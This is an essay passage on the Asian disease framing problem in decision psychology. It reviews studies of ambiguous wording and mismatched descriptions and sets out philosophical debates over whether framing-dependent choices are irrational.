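People may not notice the word "exactly", and adding it still leaves half of each option unstated. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) addressed both problems by training participants to treat the numbers as exact and to work out the missing half. They tested this understanding before and after the choices, and the framing effect remained after they excluded people who failed. The effect therefore does not depend on people reading the numbers as lower bounds, although such readings may enlarge it among people without this training.

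The word "some" can mean "some but not all" or "some and possibly all", which creates a related difficulty for fuzzy-trace theory. The theory depends on the second meaning, because it counts saving all 600 people as "some saved". If "some" excluded "all", the gain-frame gamble would become "all saved or none saved", and the sure option would no longer be so clearly preferable. But on the second meaning, the sure option becomes "some and possibly all will be saved" in one frame and "some and possibly all will die" in the other, and these descriptions are not equivalent. The theory then contains a vague version of Mandel's hypothesis, even though its proponents hold that people see the options as equivalent and choose differently anyway.

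Defenders of the gist theory could reply that people store the exact numbers alongside the gist, so someone might know that exactly 200 people will live and still choose by the thought that some will. The training experiment is consistent with this, since its participants showed the effect even though they knew what the numbers meant. But this reply implies that people choose by the gist out of habit, despite what they know, and the experiment does not show that the habit involves "some" and "none" in particular.

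### Matching the descriptions

DeKay and Dou tested these possibilities together in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. An option's description can mention its good aspect, its bad aspect or both. With two options, that makes nine combinations in each frame and 81 ways to pair a gain-frame version with a loss-frame version. The descriptions match in nine of those pairs, where both frames mention the same aspects of each option and only the verbs differ.

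In one study, 906 people online and 521 students each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. How good or bad the descriptions sounded explained much of the variation in choices, but a framing effect remained after the researchers accounted for this. Among the online participants, and in the two samples combined, the effect was significant even when both options were fully described. That result contradicted earlier studies and was based on only 97 people. The sure option was also always listed first, which can enlarge the effect.

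DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 Americans, put the options in random order and assigned 477 people to the fully described versions. The table shows how often people chose the gamble when its own description was complete. Because the stakes in the experiment varied, the table uses the numbers of lives from the original problem.

| What the sure option mentions | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
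|---|---|---|
| The 200 who live | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| The 400 who die | 35.2% | 47.5% |
| Both | 25.0% | 34.9% |

In the standard problem, the percentages under the two frames are 23.8% and 47.5%, a gap of about 24 points. When both options are fully described, the gap is about 10 points, roughly two fifths as large. Cohen's d, calculated from the odds, is about 0.59 for the first gap and 0.26 for the second. The remaining effect was significant whichever option came first, and in three of the four scenarios.

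The other rows show roughly how much of the standard effect comes from which people the sure option mentions and how much comes from the verb. Mentioning the 400 who die instead of the 200 who live, with the same verb, raised the share of people who gambled by 11 points under "saved" wording and 22 under "die" wording. Switching the verb from "saved" to "die" raised it by 2 points when the option mentioned the 200 and by 12 when it mentioned the 400. On average, the people mentioned account for about 70% of the standard effect and the verb for about 30%. The four percentages behind these comparisons each come from only about 60 people, but DeKay's statistical model of all 18 descriptions implies nearly the same division.

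Earlier studies may have missed the remaining effect because most had fewer than 100 people choosing between complete descriptions. A study in which 100 people each made one choice would miss a 10-percentage-point gap about four times in five.

The lower-bound hypothesis does not explain the remainder, because a complete description accounts for everyone. It is harder to judge how much of the other 70% it explains because, as DeKay points out, its simplest version predicts the same preferences as the valence account for all 18 descriptions. There is one piece of indirect evidence against the hypothesis. The description of the gamble influenced choices nearly twice as much as that of the sure option, even though Mandel had found that lower-bound readings were less common for gambles.

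DeKay attributes the remainder to phrases with "not" sounding milder than phrases with "no". "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", so adding it to the sure option cancels only part of the good news about the 200. In the loss frame, adding "200 people will not die" likewise cancels only part of the bad news about the 400. He scored good news as +1 and bad news as −1, and estimated that the phrases with "not" count for only 0.23. A fully described sure option then scores about +0.39 in the gain frame and −0.39 in the loss frame, compared with +1 and −1 under the standard wording. This predicts an effect 39% as large as the standard one, close to what he observed.

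DeKay added this version after planning the study and estimated its key number from the same data, which makes the close fit less impressive. Using the same number also removed the unexplained effect in the two earlier samples, so it is not merely a product of chance in the new sample. But prospect theory could also explain such a remaining effect if "saved" and "die" still lead some people to adopt different reference points when they have all the information. Separating the two explanations would require complete descriptions that keep "saved" and "die" but avoid "not".

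## Whether choosing differently is irrational

Ambiguous wording cannot explain the whole effect, because a smaller effect remains when both frames state what happens to all 600 people. Whether people who still switch are making a mistake depends on how strictly rational choice requires description invariance, the principle that preferences should not change when the same options are described differently.

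### The case for invariance

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, ranked the assumptions behind expected utility theory by how hard they are to give up. The easiest to give up is cancellation, the rule that a choice should depend only on the circumstances in which the options lead to different results, and many theorists had already dropped it. Transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) is more secure but still open to question. Dominance, which forbids choosing an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none, seems essential. So does invariance, which requires that a choice not depend on how the options are worded. Theorists rarely state invariance because they define an option by its outcomes and probabilities, which already excludes wording.

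When people violated cancellation, theorists could weaken their account of rational choice to fit the behaviour. Tversky and Kahneman thought theorists could not do the same with invariance, because rewording a choice without changing its outcomes gives no reason to choose differently. They concluded that no single theory can describe both how people choose and how they should choose.

Their rule covers descriptions that the decision maker would, on reflection, regard as versions of the same problem, so whether it applies depends on that person's judgment and not the experimenter's. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman had asserted that people "would wish their preferences to be independent of frame". They compared the situation to travelling through mountains and seeing two peaks swap their apparent order of height. The traveller knows that one impression was wrong, even without knowing which.

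Tversky and Kahneman wrote that such reversals are not "necessarily irrational", because searching for other ways to describe a problem takes effort, and it can be sensible to save that effort by acting on the first description that comes to mind. Noticing an inconsistency also doesn't always show people how to fix it. In their money problem, 73% of people chose the worse pair of bets, but the better pair was obvious once someone added the bets up. In the disease problem, people who discover that they would accept 200 sure survivors but refuse 400 sure deaths can tell that one of their answers must change, but they have no similar way to work out which.

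### Could people simply be indifferent?

The two programmes save the same number of lives on average, so someone who cares only about that average does nothing wrong by letting the wording decide. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that any pattern of choices is permissible for such a person.

This defence works only when the options are exactly tied, and the metastudy found framing effects even when the averages differ. Framing effects also appear in medical choices where the options are not tied. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by McNeil and colleagues on treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 people who had surgery, 10 died during or soon after the operation and 34 were alive after five years. Of 100 who had radiation, nobody died during treatment but only 22 were alive after five years. Of the participants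 who read these figures as survival rates, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read them as mortality rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

Prospect theory predicts choices that can't be defended as indifference between the options. For the typical student from the 1992 study, the gamble is worth 174 sure survivors in the gain frame and 287 in the loss frame. The theory therefore predicts that this student would choose "180 people will be saved" over the gamble, but would choose the gamble over "320 people will die", which leaves 280 people alive. Together, the two choices imply a preference for 180 survivors over 280.

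The cost is easiest to see if the choices concern two separate epidemics, each threatening 600 people.

| Choices | Survivors if the gamble fails (2/3) | Survivors if it succeeds (1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 180 saved for sure in the first epidemic, gamble in the second | 180 | 780 |
| Gamble in the first epidemic, 280 saved for sure in the second | 280 | 880 |

The student picks the top row, which leaves 100 fewer people alive whether the gamble succeeds or fails. These figures illustrate what prospect theory predicts and are not experimental data. But the problem arises whatever causes the switch, even if the theory is wrong. Anyone whose choice changes with the wording, both when the sure option saves 190 people and when it saves 210, can end up ranking 190 survivors above 210.

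### What a speaker's wording tells a listener

Someone who calls a glass half empty usually also conveys that it used to be fuller. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage. They argue that two logically equivalent descriptions, each true whenever the other is, can still give a listener different information. In one of their experiments, people poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount. Those who then had to hand over "a half-empty cup" were more likely than others to pick the one that had started full.

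McKenzie and colleagues also describe a study of how people rate basketball players, in which this kind of inference produced a framing effect. People valued a player more if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%", and those who read "made" tended to infer that a typical player scores less often. Another group read both figures for the player, along with an earlier participant's guess about the typical player. The guesses alone reproduced the difference in ratings. People who knew basketball well, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller effect.

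When an experimenter assigns the wording at random, it gives no information about the facts. But participants don't know the wording is random, and reading meaning into a speaker's choice of words serves them well outside the experiment, so their inference is reasonable even though it is mistaken here.

This defence is hard to extend to the disease problem because both options carry the same frame, so any information that "saved" conveys would have to favour the sure option over the gamble. Defenders would need to show that speakers talk of lives saved in particular circumstances, and that the sure option is the better choice in those circumstances. McKenzie and colleagues concede that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown this for risky choices. Leakage also does not easily explain why some people still switch after reading both versions, since they know that both descriptions came from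 the same source.

On the lower-bound reading, the frames would differ in what they state as well as in what they suggest. The philosopher Sarah Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, points out that this could explain people's choices without justifying them. Readers who take the numbers as minimums choose reasonably only if the sentences mean that in context, which depends on disputed questions about what number words mean.

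### Preferences with gaps

Expected utility theory assumes completeness, which means that a rational person can rank any two options, either preferring one or finding them exactly equal. McKenzie and colleagues reject this assumption. A shopper may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 and have no exact price at which buying and not buying are equally good. Having no ranking differs from indifference, because one more survivor would settle a choice between two programmes that a person finds exactly equal, while even ten more may not settle it if the person has no ranking of them.

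In the disease problem, someone might want to guarantee that some people live and also want to give everyone a chance, without having decided how many sure survivors that chance is worth. Suppose this person has no ranking between the gamble and any programme that saves between 174 and 287 people for certain. They could then choose 180 sure survivors over the gamble, or the gamble over 280 sure survivors, without going against their values. They can still rank 280 survivors above 180. Preferring 180 to the gamble and the gamble to 280 would commit them to preferring 180 to 280, but having no ranking in either case does not.

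Incomplete preferences therefore permit each choice, but the two choices together still lose 100 lives. McKenzie and colleagues accept that choices which are harmless in isolation can go wrong in combination. They answer that the wording can settle a choice that a person's preferences leave open, but that later choices should be consistent with it. Someone who has taken 180 sure survivors over the gamble should then treat the gamble as no better than 180, and so prefer a programme that saves 280 to the gamble, even if its description counts the 320 who die. Someone who began by taking the gamble over 280 should later refuse to give it up for 180.

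On this account, the 1981 experiment doesn't show that anyone was irrational, because no respondent had an earlier choice to stay consistent with. Even a person who chooses differently in the two frames loses no lives on average, since both programs save an expected 200 people. But the account requires people's preferences to be incomplete over a wide range. Switching can't prove that they are, because prospect theory predicts the same switching from people who have a firm preference in each frame.

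Researchers also disagree about what people think of their own switching. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) reported, without giving figures, that respondents who saw their conflicting answers were puzzled and wished to be consistent. Frisch (1993) asked people who had switched choices between the two versions of the disease problem whether both should get the same answer. In one experiment 69% said yes, and in another 47% did.

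McKenzie and colleagues showed both versions of a slightly modified disease problem to the same people. In the gain frame, 71% chose the sure option, compared with 55% in the loss frame, and about a fifth of participants switched between the two. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those who switched rated giving different answers at 1.3 on average, while the others rated it at 0.1. Reading arguments for and against invariance hardly changed these ratings.

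These results weaken the claim that everyone wants their choices to be unaffected by framing, but they do little to show that switching is reasonable. The figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, and people may rate their own recent answers generously. McKenzie and colleagues also note that Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) took a different approach and got rather different results. More importantly, switching between equal programmes does no visible harm. In the money problem, people stopped choosing the worse pair once they could see that it was worse, and someone who approves of switching at 200 survivors might likewise reconsider after seeing the table of two epidemics.

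### Knowing that the outcomes are the same

In *Rational framing effects*, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) argues that it can be rational to value an outcome differently under two descriptions, even when you know they describe the same outcome. His example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter for his fleet to sail. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. According to Bermúdez, each description brings out real reasons that the other obscures, and a rational person facing a complicated situation should respond to all of them.

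Bermúdez does not extend this defence to the disease problem. He argues that people in the classic experiments typically fail to see that the outcomes are equivalent, and back-pedal when someone points it out. He seems to overstate the back-pedalling, since Frisch found that between 31% and 53% of those who switched did not think the two versions called for the same answer. Even so, it is hard to name a reason that a reader could see in "400 people will die" but not in "200 people will be saved". Under either wording, a reader can see that one programme guarantees some survivors and the other gives everyone a chance.

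Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects to the defence itself. If Agamemnon knows that both descriptions refer to the same death, he can think about that death apart from either description, and his preferences need not be limited to the described versions. He still has to decide whether the death should happen. Other commentators argued that Bermúdez conceded too much, since even simple framing effects have a rational basis in the information that labels and sentence structure convey. For the disease problem, that reply depends on the same evidence that the argument from leakage lacks.

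### Killing, letting die and counting lives

Moral philosophers often test principles against judgements about particular cases, so the influence of wording on choices about lives challenges their method. Tamara Horowitz made this argument in *Philosophical Intuitions and Psychological Theory* (1998), using two cases from Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn. In one, a rescuer can save either five people or one, and most people think it permissible to leave the one. In the other, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road, and most people think that wrong. Quinn attributed the difference to the distinction between killing and letting die.

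Horowitz proposed that prospect theory could explain the difference between the two judgements instead. On this account, people take the trapped person's survival as the reference point, so that death counts as a loss. They see the person who needs rescue as already doomed, so that failing to help counts as a forgone gain. Because losses weigh more heavily than forgone gains, the two judgements would differ even if killing were no worse than letting die.

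The disease problem supports this argument less than its fame suggests, because Horowitz relies on loss aversion, which cancels out of prospect theory's explanation of the problem. Frances Kamm replied in the same year that the distinction between losing and not gaining differs from the one between harming and not aiding. A drowning person, for example, stands to lose their life, yet a bystander who does nothing has not killed them.

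Dreisbach and Guevara reverse Horowitz's explanation. According to the blog post *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects* (2017), they argue "400 will die" suggests that something other than the disease, perhaps the programme itself, causes the deaths. Readers who take it that way see one programme that rescues 200 people and another that kills 400. Their choices would then reflect the distinction between killing and letting die, so Horowitz could not use them to explain that distinction away.

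Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, also thinks that moral reasons may justify the usual choices, but his data give this limited support. Participants' ratings of how far each of the four programmes would "harm" or "kill" many people did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence against Dreisbach and Guevara, because the participants had already seen all four descriptions together. They did judge the gambles fairer than the sure options in both frames, perhaps because a gamble leaves everyone with the same fate. This may explain why some people gamble, but not why choices change with the frame, because participants rated the gamble fairest in the gain frame, where people usually choose it less often.

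Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Circular Altruism* (2008) draws a different lesson from a version in which the averages are unequal. One option saves 400 people for certain. The other has a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody, which averages 450. Yudkowsky says that most people take the certain 400, and that some protest that nobody should gamble with human lives. When the same options are described as 100 certain deaths or a 10% chance of 500 deaths, he says, most people gamble, and they could protest just as strongly against condemning 100 people to certain death. He gives no data, but the 1992 curves predict both choices. He thinks people should multiply lives by probabilities and take the gamble under either description.

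Anyone who would make both protests cannot be relying on a settled principle about risk, but it does not follow that they should maximise the average number of lives saved. The person from the first section, whose utility is the square root of the number who live, would only just prefer Yudkowsky's gamble, with an expected utility of 20.1 against 20. Someone slightly more cautious would take the certain 400 under both descriptions, which satisfies invariance. To show that this person is wrong, Yudkowsky needs the moral premise that saving the five-hundredth life matters as much as saving the first.
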